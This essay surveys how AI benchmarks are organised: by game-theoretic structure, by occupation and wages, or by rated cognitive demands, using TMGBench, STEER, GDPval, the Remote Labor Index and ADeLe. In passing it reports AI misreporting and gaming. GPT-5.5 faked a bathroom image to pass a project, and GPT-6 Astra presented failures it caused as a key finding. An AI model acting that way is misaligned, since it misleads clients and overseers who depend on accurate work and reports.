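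*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) traces the list of 78 games to a classification that Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published in 1966. David Robinson and David Goforth later counted mirror images as separate games and arranged the resulting 144 in a 12-by-12 grid, which they called a periodic table because neighbouring games have similar properties.

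This list shows a large gap in earlier research. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), whose *TMGBench* benchmark covers all 144 games, point out that most studies of language models had used a few famous ones, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes. These are all symmetric, so a benchmark built from them would leave out every game where the two players are in different positions. Researchers can't check a finance benchmark for gaps in the same way, because there is no list of all possible finance questions.

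The number of games depends on what counts as the same game. If players can be indifferent between outcomes, there are 726 games instead of 78. A classification that considers only the players' best responses has 15 classes.

Rankings also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose they get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile if the partner is more than 50% likely to join in. If a shared stag is worth 100 instead of 4, a probability just above 1% is enough. Both versions have the same rankings and so the same place in the grid, but a cautious player might hunt the stag only in the second.

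### Answers that builders can calculate

Once a builder has fixed the payoffs, a short program can find a game's equilibria by checking, for each outcome, whether either player would gain by switching. If the players cannot randomise, 108 of the 144 games have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. Models tested on TMGBench must list every equilibrium, so the right answer for the last 18 games is an empty list. The builder can establish these answers without a panel of experts, which a question about how to treat a patient might require.

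A calculated answer can still be wrong if it was calculated for a different game from the one the models played, as happened with the bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Players' values in that game run from 1 to 6. The first version of the paper gave the equilibrium rate of bluffing among players with values of 1 to 3 as 34%, and the corrected figure is two-thirds. In the equilibrium the researchers found, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else tells the truth. A third of claims at each level from 3 to 6 are then bluffs, which is the rate at which challenging breaks even.

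A model that bluffed 34% of the time would have looked perfect under the old target. Supporters can fairly reply that the researchers found the error and corrected it exactly, which is rarely possible when an answer key rests on expert opinion. But the researchers do not claim this equilibrium is unique. If there are others, a model could play one and still miss the target.

There is also a trade-off between exact answers and hard questions. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, found the correct set of equilibria in 99% of TMGBench's bare games, which give only a payoff table. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored about the same, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93%. GPT-4o scored 52% when it answered at once and 80% when it reasoned step by step. These games no longer separate the best models, so they are now useful mainly for testing what happens when builders add a story.

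### New questions from one structure

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall the answers instead of working them out. A test builder who knows an item's structure can reduce this risk by keeping the structure and changing the numbers and the cover story.

*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of economic reasoning, lists 64 "elements of rationality". Each is an ability, such as choosing a best response or ignoring money already spent, that can be tested with questions that have a definite right answer. The benchmark includes questions for 49 of the elements, and these vary by domain and by difficulty, which is labelled by school grade level.

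In one of their questions, job P pays $82,500 a year and job Q pays $75,000 with a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. Job Q pays more on average, at $85,000. In another question, drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of worsening the health of 500, while drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of worsening the health of 1,000. The calculation is similar, but saving a life and worsening someone's health are not on a single scale, as dollars are. This doesn't affect the answer here, because drug X saves more patients on average (525 against 500) and harms fewer (325 against 500). If the drug that saved more patients had also harmed more, the question would have needed an ethical judgement that the salary question did not.

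A follow-up, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), produced questions on a much larger scale. Its 58 elements cover markets in which no single buyer or seller can affect the price, so it doesn't test strategic patterns, but its method would work for them. The researchers wrote templates by hand and had a language model rewrite them for up to 10 domains, including medicine, sport and gambling. The model sometimes changed the economic meaning, so they checked these versions and corrected any errors. The model then rewrote them from five perspectives, such as first and second person, and varied the wording. Finally, a program filled in random numbers and calculated the answers. The researchers checked 500 of the finished templates for each element and judged 99.88% to be valid.

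TMGBench tests whether a story makes a game harder. GPT-4o wrote five stories for each of the 144 games, on topics such as business, law and transport, and people reviewed them. Wang and colleagues report that the stories significantly lowered the scores of o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemma 3 model. The largest fall was Claude's on games with no equilibrium, where it got 86% right from the bare payoff tables and less than a quarter as many from the stories. Claude's scores also varied widely between stories for the same game.

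Errors in the stories may explain some of this fall. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Sarah owns a small coffee shop and can keep her prices or lower them, while Mark owns a large chain and can expand into her area or stay out. The payoff table gives Sarah 3 if she keeps her prices and Mark expands, but only 1 if she keeps them and he stays out. The accompanying list of her preferences reverses these two outcomes. Mark stays out under both versions, but the mistake changes Sarah's best choice, which is to lower her prices according to the table and keep them according to the list.

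The story follows the table, so a model that read only the story could find the intended equilibrium, but it would have to accept that a small coffee shop gains when a big chain moves in next door. A model that relied on its knowledge of business would get the question wrong. One faulty example cannot show how common the problem is, but this one passed human review, so a builder has to check that each new story has the right payoffs and is also believable.

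### Tracing a failure to a step

A developer cannot use a low score on finance questions to work out what to fix. Raman and colleagues tried to make scores more informative by drawing a dependency graph, which links each element to the simpler ones it relies on. One element is repeatedly removing dominated strategies, in which the solver crosses out any action that a player never has reason to choose, then looks again at what remains. To do this, a model has to read a payoff table, rank payoffs consistently, keep track of what the other player believes, find best responses and recognise a dominated action. If the model fails, an evaluator can test each of these abilities separately.

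The 14 models tested in STEER, which are now old, almost always did worse on an advanced element than on the elements it depends on. The main exception was that they were better at finding an equilibrium than at removing dominated strategies. Raman and colleagues concluded that too few of the benchmark's equilibrium questions used games that required removing dominated strategies. The graph revealed this weakness in the benchmark, which an overall score would have hidden.

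STEER-ME provides more detailed diagnoses, which a developer could act on. In one element, the model must work out how someone should spread spending over time when they will receive income in each of the next two years. Income that arrives in two years needs discounting twice, for example by 0.99 × 0.99. In 36% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discounted both years' income only once. On questions about the economic loss caused by a monopoly, the model used the same wrong formula in nearly 44% of its responses.

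Correct answers can be just as misleading about the reasoning behind them. STEER-ME's questions are multiple choice, and some are about how much labour a firm should hire to maximise its profit. In every correct answer that Raman and colleagues checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model had tried each option in the profit formula and picked the most profitable. Without the options, no model got more than 10% of these questions right.

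The researchers found these errors by studying the models' working, and evaluators could do the same with a finance or medical benchmark. Organising by structure makes this easier because evaluators know the correct steps in advance, as they do for the contractor's bonus. But a benchmark that sorted its items into "principal-agent" and "signalling" and reported only a percentage for each would help a developer little more than one that reported a percentage for finance.

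### Measuring the weakest domain

If a structure requires the same reasoning in every domain, a model that handles it in one domain should handle it in the others. STEER checks this by measuring domain robustness, which is the model's accuracy in its worst domain. A model that scores 90% on an element in finance, 88% in technology and 55% in medicine has a domain robustness of 55%. This measure is sensible for a hospital because the average of 78% would hide the low score in medicine.

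Chance lowers this measure, because the lowest of several scores is likely to be an unlucky one. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten domains, and the benchmark has 50 questions in each. Its lowest score will be about 71% on average, even though no domain is harder for it. An evaluator therefore needs many questions per domain, or an estimate of how low the lowest score would fall by chance alone.

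Raman and colleagues found large differences in performance between domains in STEER, even for models with high average scores. GPT-4 Turbo was worst at choosing the option with the highest expected value when the options were medical treatments. Its choices there were less consistent, but not more cautious or more reckless. The researchers suspect that its developer had trained it to treat medicine as a sensitive subject, but they did not test this. GPT-3.5 Turbo was most likely to commit the sunk cost fallacy when the investment was a medical project.

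In STEER-ME, scores generally varied little between domains, with some exceptions. The largest gaps were on questions about the welfare theorems, which state when competitive markets produce efficient results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 66 percentage points higher when the story was about consumer goods, such as apples and mugs, than when it was about technology. The gap was 48 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 28 for GPT-4o mini. Raman and colleagues suggest that models recognised the kind of problem in the consumer goods stories because apples and mugs are familiar from economics exercises. In the technology stories, the models often did not understand the question.

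These results support organising by structure, because only a benchmark that tests the same thing in several domains could have revealed the gaps. But they also weaken the case. If a model can apply a theorem in a story about mugs but not in one about software, a single score for that theorem is a poor guide to what the model will do in a new domain.

### What matrix games leave out

The list of 144 games is complete only for a very small class. If each of the two players has three actions instead of two, there are nine outcomes to rank, and the same counting method gives about 3.7 billion games. With three players who have two actions each, it gives about 8.2 trillion. A benchmark could not include them all, so its builders would have to choose among them, as the builders of a finance benchmark choose among tasks.

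A more serious objection is that the 144 games leave out most of what makes principal-agent, signalling and mechanism-design problems difficult. In these games, both players know all the payoffs and choose at the same time. Nobody has private information, offers a contract or writes the rules. Forcing the contractor problem into this form shows what goes wrong. Suppose the hospital can offer a bonus of 16 or no bonus, and the contractor can be careful or careless. In each cell, the hospital's expected payoff comes first.

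| | Contractor is careful | Contractor is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Bonus of 16** | 67.2, 6.8 | 33.6, 6.4 |
| **No bonus** | 80, −6 | 40, 0 |

If the hospital and the contractor choose at the same time, the hospital does better without the bonus whatever the contractor does. The contractor will then be careless, and the hospital gets 40. In reality, the hospital announces the contract first. If it offers the bonus, the contractor is careful and the hospital gets 67.2. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the order of moves changes whether the hospital should offer the bonus. A larger table could list the contractor's plans for responding to each offer, but that game is not one of the 144.

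Supporters could list features of games instead of whole games. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) comes close to this with 22 games, including bargaining, bluffing and finding hidden enemies. It describes each game by what is hidden (nothing, some facts or the players' roles) and by how the players communicate (not at all, in set forms or freely). This gives nine combinations, and a builder can easily see which have no games.

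Sorting by structure revealed differences that an overall score would have hidden. The ten models ranked differently in different families of game, and in three of the five families the differences were larger than He and colleagues could attribute to measurement error. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games. Performance also depended on the role a model played. In a game about secret saboteurs, GPT-5-mini was the best model on the side that tries to keep the saboteurs out, but only average as a saboteur. However, each game has its own fixed cover story, so the results don't show how much of a model's performance comes from the structure and how much from the setting. SocialGym also has no family for contracts or for designing rules, although it includes hidden information.

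Other benchmarks fill parts of the gap. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) adds contracts, payments and a mediator to matrix games, but the models play under these arrangements and do not design them. STEER's list of elements includes private information, auctions and matching, though the paper describes no element that concerns pay for hidden effort. Its main charts show scores for matrix games, sequential games and voting, but not for private information or mechanism design.

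### The benchmark that is still missing

A fair test of the case for structure would need a crossed design, in which every pattern appears in every domain. If a benchmark had principal-agent, signalling and mechanism-design items in each of medicine, finance, law and software, for example, researchers could compare how much scores vary between patterns with how much they vary between domains. No benchmark from 2026 appears to have this design. Malenfant covers only hidden effort, and Hoshino and colleagues cover only matching.

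KWBench comes closest, with 223 tasks that cover all three patterns and are mostly based on real incidents at work. The model receives documents such as contracts, emails and spreadsheets and has to produce something like a memo or a decision, without being told which pattern is involved. In one task, a company pays developers a bounty for finding bugs, and the number found rises by 316%. In the task's data, 67% of the bugs were found by the developer who had written the faulty code. Every model praised the scheme's success, and none pointed out that it paid developers to create bugs and then find them.

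Maloo found that models did much worse on tasks filed under a strategic pattern than on ordinary professional work. The pass rate was 0% for mechanism design, 35% for information and signalling and 39% for principal-agent problems, compared with 67% for financial analysis. These rates seem to count a task as passed if any of eight leading models passed it, since Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models, passed only 27.9% of the tasks.

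The comparison cannot show that strategic structure caused the difference, because KWBench does not test each pattern across the same set of domains. It classifies 85 tasks by pattern, 33 by the kind of judgement they need and 105 by domain or activity, such as healthcare or research planning. The mechanism-design and financial-analysis tasks therefore differ in documents, subject matter and marking criteria as well as in structure.

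It is also unclear what the models lacked. Maloo reports that they could explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, and argues that they failed to recognise when to use them, but acknowledges that nobody has yet run the same tasks with the pattern named. That test would show whether the problem is recognition, in which case scores would rise sharply, or whether the models cannot apply an idea even when they know which one they need.

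KWBench also loses one of the main advantages of organising by structure, because its answers cannot be calculated. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades each response against 15 yes-or-no criteria, and a response that fails any of the five mandatory ones scores zero. The criteria rest on expert views about what a good professional would notice. Some are disputable, such as the rule that a performance plan for a litigious employee must not include goals that depend on colleagues. The tasks that look most like real work therefore need the expert judgement that supporters of organising by structure hoped to avoid.

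## The case for organising by industry or occupation

KWBench relied on expert judgement because its tasks looked like real work. People who organise benchmarks by industry or occupation don't see this reliance as a drawback, because they want to know whether a model can do a particular job and think a professional in that job is the best judge.

Most deployers want to know whether a model can do a particular job. Suppose a hospital wants a model to manage its cleaning contracts. A high score on principal-agent problems would not be enough evidence that the model can do this, because those problems include figures such as how much careful cleaning lowers the chance of an infection, and so test only the last step of the job. In a real hospital, somebody first has to estimate these figures from infection records and find out whether the existing contract allows a bonus.

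A test that leaves out the professional setting can miss an agent's omissions, as an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows. *DAYJOB* is a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data and evaluations. A client moved out of her home in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The AI agent correctly answered that she would meet the residence requirement for a valuable exemption on either date. But it did not warn her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. A tax adviser would mark the agent down for this, although it would have earned full marks on an exam question about the two dates, because the client did not know enough to ask about the deadline.

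Scores for separate domains can also change which model a company should buy. Lee compares two models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points lower on software engineering.

### Choosing tasks by wages

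Governments collect statistics on occupations, such as how many accountants work in the US and what they earn. Nobody collects comparable figures for game-theoretic patterns, such as how many hours people spend on signalling problems. Only builders who sample tasks by occupation can therefore use such figures to say how much of the economy their benchmark covers.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) uses these statistics to choose its tasks. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector picked the roughly five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. GPT-4o classified the tasks, which came from O\*NET, a US government database. The selection produced 44 occupations, whose workers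 together earn $3 trillion a year.

Wages determined which occupations entered the benchmark, but not how much each one counts toward the score. Every occupation has at least 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320 and five in the public set of 220. Suppose a model matches professionals on 60% of tasks in an occupation whose workers earn $300 billion in total, and on 20% in one whose workers earn $30 billion. Its simple average over the two occupations is 40%, but its wage-weighted average is 56%. The wages are public, so anyone can calculate the weighted average.

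Wages may not be the right weights for every user. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the best models are worth their price. Their benchmark covers 11 domains, including chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. When they released the benchmark in early November 2026, the best model scored 12%. Their weights suit people tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's are better for studying the wider workforce. A hospital would do better to weight tasks by the hours its own staff spend on them.

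Broader coverage can also leave each occupation with very few tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 further tasks, which add 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as purchasing managers, but average little more than two tasks per new occupation. According to the paper, the collection is not a GDP-weighted sample.

### Grading against professional work

GDPval's tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who based them on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report or spreadsheet. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's, with neither labelled. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is at least as good.

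Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original 2025 results, at 47.6%. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably even better.

The *Remote Labor Index* uses projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They excluded categories they could not test fairly, such as those involving physical labour, and bought samples of past work from freelancers in the rest. They added some projects from other sources, for a total of 240, including architectural plans, animated videos and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours.

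Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to the required standard in October 2025. By about July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores also depend on the tools around the model. In the July tests, each model had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised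 its drafts.

GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks use real professional work, though the Remote Labor Index projects are longer and more often involve 3D models, video or audio. A claim that a model can do "real work" therefore means little unless readers know which tasks the model was tested on.

Expert grading takes many hours of work. GDPval's graders made nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the public set, and each comparison took more than an hour. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so professional standards are partly a matter of opinion. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of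 the time.

Replacing the experts with a model can badly inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match the human pass rate for earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to see this. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

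### A test on one employer's work

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task, with about as much context as a new employee would get. The score was the share of Epoch's requirements that the work met, and only work that met all of them would be good enough to use.

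Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of what the missing 35% can involve. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested two newer models that roughly tie on Epoch's general index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Epoch could not have predicted the 17-point gap from its index, which is good evidence for testing models on the job in question.

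It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at professional work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra led the paper's benchmark, although it was poor at software engineering. Epoch's test has only 11 tasks, so a 17-point gap in the average could come from three tasks on which the models differed by about 60 points each. The scores may also understate what the models can do for Epoch, because the researchers removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time.

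### What an occupational score leaves unexplained

An occupational score gives little information about why a model failed. GPT-5's work in GDPval lost to the human's mainly because of bad formatting, and stray black squares appeared in more than half of the PDFs it produced. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work more carefully, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A low score on accountants' tasks could therefore reflect a problem with PDFs rather than accounting. The researchers found the formatting problems by grouping graders' comments from all occupations by type of error.

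Success on some tasks in an occupation may not carry over to others. Suppose a model can match professionals on half of the tasks in every occupation. If it is tested on five random tasks from each, it has a 19% chance of succeeding on at least four, so it would look strong in about eight of GDPval's 44 occupations by luck alone. A buyer who looked only at those eight results would overestimate how much of the work the model can do.

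Testing more tasks would reduce the role of luck, but the buyer would still have to judge which new tasks resemble the tested ones. The time a task takes a person does not help the buyer predict whether a model will succeed on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on longer projects. Models could finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

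Both benchmarks also omit much of the strategic part of a job. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require human interaction. They could test a purchasing manager's work on a spreadsheet of quotes, but not a negotiation with a supplier who responds to each offer. This weakens the claim that an occupational benchmark tests the whole job. The builders could add such tasks, but they would then have to decide how the supplier behaves, which supporters of organising by structure would call specifying a game.

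Epoch AI blames such restrictions for the small economic effect of AI in early 2026, even after models had matched professionals on GDPval. It argues that benchmark builders prefer tidy tasks because such tasks are easier to grade. Epoch AI's explanation for the small effect is plausible, but slow adoption could also explain it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

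### Business tasks with a known best answer

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) combines business settings with answers that a program can calculate. Its three tasks are procurement, scheduling and pricing. In each, a model has 100 attempts to make a good decision and must learn the facts it needs from the results of earlier attempts.

In procurement, the model has a budget and a list of deals on office equipment. It knows the prices but not how useful each product is. After each attempt, it learns how many workers its purchase would support. The small example below has invented numbers but the same kind of formula. An office has $8 to spend on screens of type A or B and desks of type C or D, and everything costs $1. Using the letters for the quantities bought, the number of workers supported is

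√((A + 3B) × (2C + D)).

The model is not given this formula. It has to discover that B is the better screen and C the better desk, and then work out how to divide the money between them.

| Attempt | Purchase | Workers supported |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 of A, 4 of D | √(4 × 4) = 4 |
| **2** | 4 of B, 4 of D | √(12 × 4) = 6.9 |
| **3** | 4 of B, 4 of C | √(12 × 8) = 9.8 |
| **4** | 5 of B, 3 of C | √(15 × 6) = 9.5 |

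The second attempt changes only the screens, so the improvement shows that B is better than A. The third does the same for the desks. The fourth moves a dollar from desks to screens, and the result falls from 9.8 to 9.5. Moving a dollar the other way would also give 9.5, so the third purchase is the best possible. A model's score is its best result divided by the best possible result. If the model had stopped after the second attempt, it would have scored 6.9 ÷ 9.8, or 71%.

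The hardest version has 100 products in ten categories. Some deals bundle several products, require a minimum order or charge an upfront fee. Testing the products one by one would use up all 100 attempts, so the model has to learn about several at once. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released in 2025, still averaged 99.6% and found the best purchase in eight of 12 cases. Fish and colleagues can make the task harder by generating larger versions, without paying experts to write new ones.

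The models ranked differently on the three tasks. Of the eight models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini came third in procurement, fifth in scheduling and sixth in pricing. Fish and colleagues think this is because procurement involves more calculation, which reasoning models are particularly good at. A single score for "business operations" would have hidden this difference.

But the tasks leave out some of what their business names imply. In real procurement, a supplier may hide defects or raise its price when it learns that the buyer is desperate. *EconEvals* has no such supplier, because Fish and colleagues chose to test one decision-maker at a time. The scheduling task is also limited in this way. The model must find a stable match between workers and tasks, but the workers never decide what to reveal. Instead, the program reports some of the pairs that make the match unstable. A high procurement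 score is therefore evidence that a model can learn which purchases work best, but not that it can handle a contractor whose effort it cannot see. Fish and colleagues' method could test that too if the program included a supplier with its own payoffs and private information.

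## The case for organising by measured demands

If *EconEvals* gave its suppliers a secret minimum price, procurement would become a bargaining problem. In a benchmark organised by strategic pattern, procurement and auctions would then be in separate categories, even though they can require almost the same reasoning. Suppose a buyer values some equipment at 60 and can make the supplier one offer, p. The supplier's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so it accepts with probability p/100. The buyer's expected gain is (60 − p) × p/100, which is highest at an offer of 30.

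Suppose the buyer instead bids for the equipment in a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid. The only rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the rival bids half of it. A bid of p, up to 50, wins with probability p/50. The expected gain is (60 − p) × p/50, so the best bid is again 30. In both the offer and this auction, the buyer has to weigh a better price against a lower chance of getting the equipment. A second-price auction doesn't require this judgement, because the buyer should bid 60 whatever the rival does. Filing by pattern would group the two auctions and separate them from the offer.

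Organising by measured demands avoids this by rating each item for what it requires of the solver, such as planning several moves ahead or inferring hidden information. The offer and the pay-your-own-bid auction would then get similar ratings. The difficult part is producing the ratings, which can come from a judge who reads the item or from a simulation of the game.

### Rating questions on 18 scales

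*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a system that uses a judge to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover knowledge of areas such as natural or social science. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. A separate measure records how easy the answer is to guess.

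The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written rubrics with three examples for each level. Five people also rated a sample of 900, then discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. However, all five had co-written the paper, so outsiders might read the rubrics differently.

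To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot how often it succeeds at each level, leaving out questions that demand a higher level on any other scale. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. A 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrates how to use these measurements with a model that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question that has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

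Ratings like these can explain scores that look inconsistent. A small DeepSeek model correctly answered 90.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but only 13.3% of the competition problems in OlymMATH Hard. Its abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these, while OlymMATH Hard problems demand around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH's easier set, but the model scored slightly lower on it because it requires more scientific knowledge.

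The ratings also show that a benchmark's label can be a poor guide to what makes it hard. Success on MedCalcBench, a benchmark of medical calculations, depended mainly on finding the relevant details in the text. Each of the 20 benchmarks failed to test some ability it claimed to test, tested abilities it didn't claim to test, or both.

Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, their method gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% for unseen tasks and 75% for unseen benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions reached 79% on unseen tasks, so the ratings had only a small advantage there. Their advantage was larger on unseen benchmarks.

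According to the paper, the ratings also predict success better than a "domain-based" classification does. That classification sorts requests into types such as summarising and technical assistance. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their ratings with industry labels such as finance and medicine, so the result is not evidence against organising by industry. They did not compare their ratings with strategic patterns either.

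For strategic tasks, the 18 scales may be coarser than the patterns they would replace. Only one of them, mind modelling, is mainly about other agents. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes it as covering how the beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions of several agents might interact. Setting a contractor's bonus, interpreting an applicant's qualification and choosing an auction's minimum price would all get a rating on this one scale. The scale's curves in a chart published by the ADeLe Team also rest on only about 340 questions, compared with about 7,000 for knowledge of applied science.

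The levels on this scale may be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues aim to make levels comparable across scales, so that roughly one person in 1,000 could answer a level 4 question. They give the Sally–Anne test as a possible level 4 question for mind modelling. In it, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds get this right. The researchers accept that the scales still need proper calibration.

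ADeLe is still at version 1.0, which has few questions at level 5 or above. The strongest of the 15 models tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the published ability profiles are of little use for judging current models.

### What a score assumes about ability

The example with four scales assumes that a model too weak in one ability will fail, however strong it is in the others. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state such assumptions, which they call a theory of capability, before interpreting scores. They compare several theories from human testing. The simplest treats every question as equally informative and averages the results, as most AI benchmarks do.

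In item response theory, a high level of one ability can make up for a low level of another. The chance of success is σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the question depends on each, and b is its difficulty. Suppose a question about bidding for bonds has a difficulty of 3 and depends equally on auction reasoning and knowledge of bonds, with a₁ and a₂ both equal to 1. A model with abilities of 4 and 0 has the same 73% chance of success as a model with abilities of 2 and 2.

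A cognitive diagnostic model, by contrast, assumes that a solver either has a skill or lacks it. In one version, the solver needs every skill the question involves. If a level of 2 is enough to have a skill, the AI model with abilities of 2 and 2 has both skills and will succeed unless it slips, while the one with abilities of 4 and 0 lacks a skill and can only guess. Depending on the theory, an evaluator could therefore recommend the two AI models equally for the bond auction or strongly prefer the one with abilities of 2 and 2.

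Jo and Wilson do not think any one theory is always best. They warn that all of the theories treat errors as random, whereas a language model may fail consistently because of how a question is worded. If a model solves an auction problem about paintings but not the same problem about bonds, the evaluator has to decide whether the difference is part of its auction ability or a distortion to average out. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record and justify such decisions.

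Some theories also assume that certain abilities depend on others, as STEER's dependency graph does for economic reasoning. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to language models in general. They list 14 broad capabilities, divide them into 91 narrower skills, and arrange them in three layers. The bottom layer includes perception, attention and memory. The middle layer includes reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and intend). The top layer includes planning and social interaction, which draw on the layers below.

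Fang and colleagues used language models to sort 15,934 research papers by the capabilities they studied. Reasoning was a main subject in 21.3% of the papers, and planning and decision-making was one in 13.5%, while six of the 14 capabilities each appeared in fewer than 2%. Theory of mind and social interaction appeared together about 31 times as often as expected by chance, although in only 62 papers. The list of capabilities can help a benchmark builder find neglected abilities, much as the list of 144 games did for two-player games. But the order of the layers comes mainly from research on human development and cognition, and Fang and colleagues did not test whether language models' abilities depend on one another in the same way.

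### Calculating demands by simulation

In *GENSTRAT* (2026), Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues calculate demands without asking a judge. Their program generates two-player card games with betting and hidden cards, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and puts three of their ten chips into the pot. Between rounds of betting, a player can look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. Kings lose points when the players compare hands. The program also writes the rulebook, so evaluators can produce games that no model has seen.

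The researchers tried 12,351 random settings and kept 2,000 games, rejecting, for example, those that ran too long or clearly favoured one seat. They then chose 50 games as different from one another as possible. To measure each game's demands, they simulated play between simple strategies, some purely random and some that had done well against random play. They used no language model's results in the five measures, which they call axes.

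| Axis | What the simulation measures |
|---|---|
| **State space** | The number of different situations that players reach, on a logarithmic scale |
| **Temporal contingency** | How far the comparison between actions changes with unseen cards and later play |
| **Opponent dependence** | How far the comparison between actions changes with the opponent's strategy |
| **Information** | How much a player loses by ignoring their own cards when planning |
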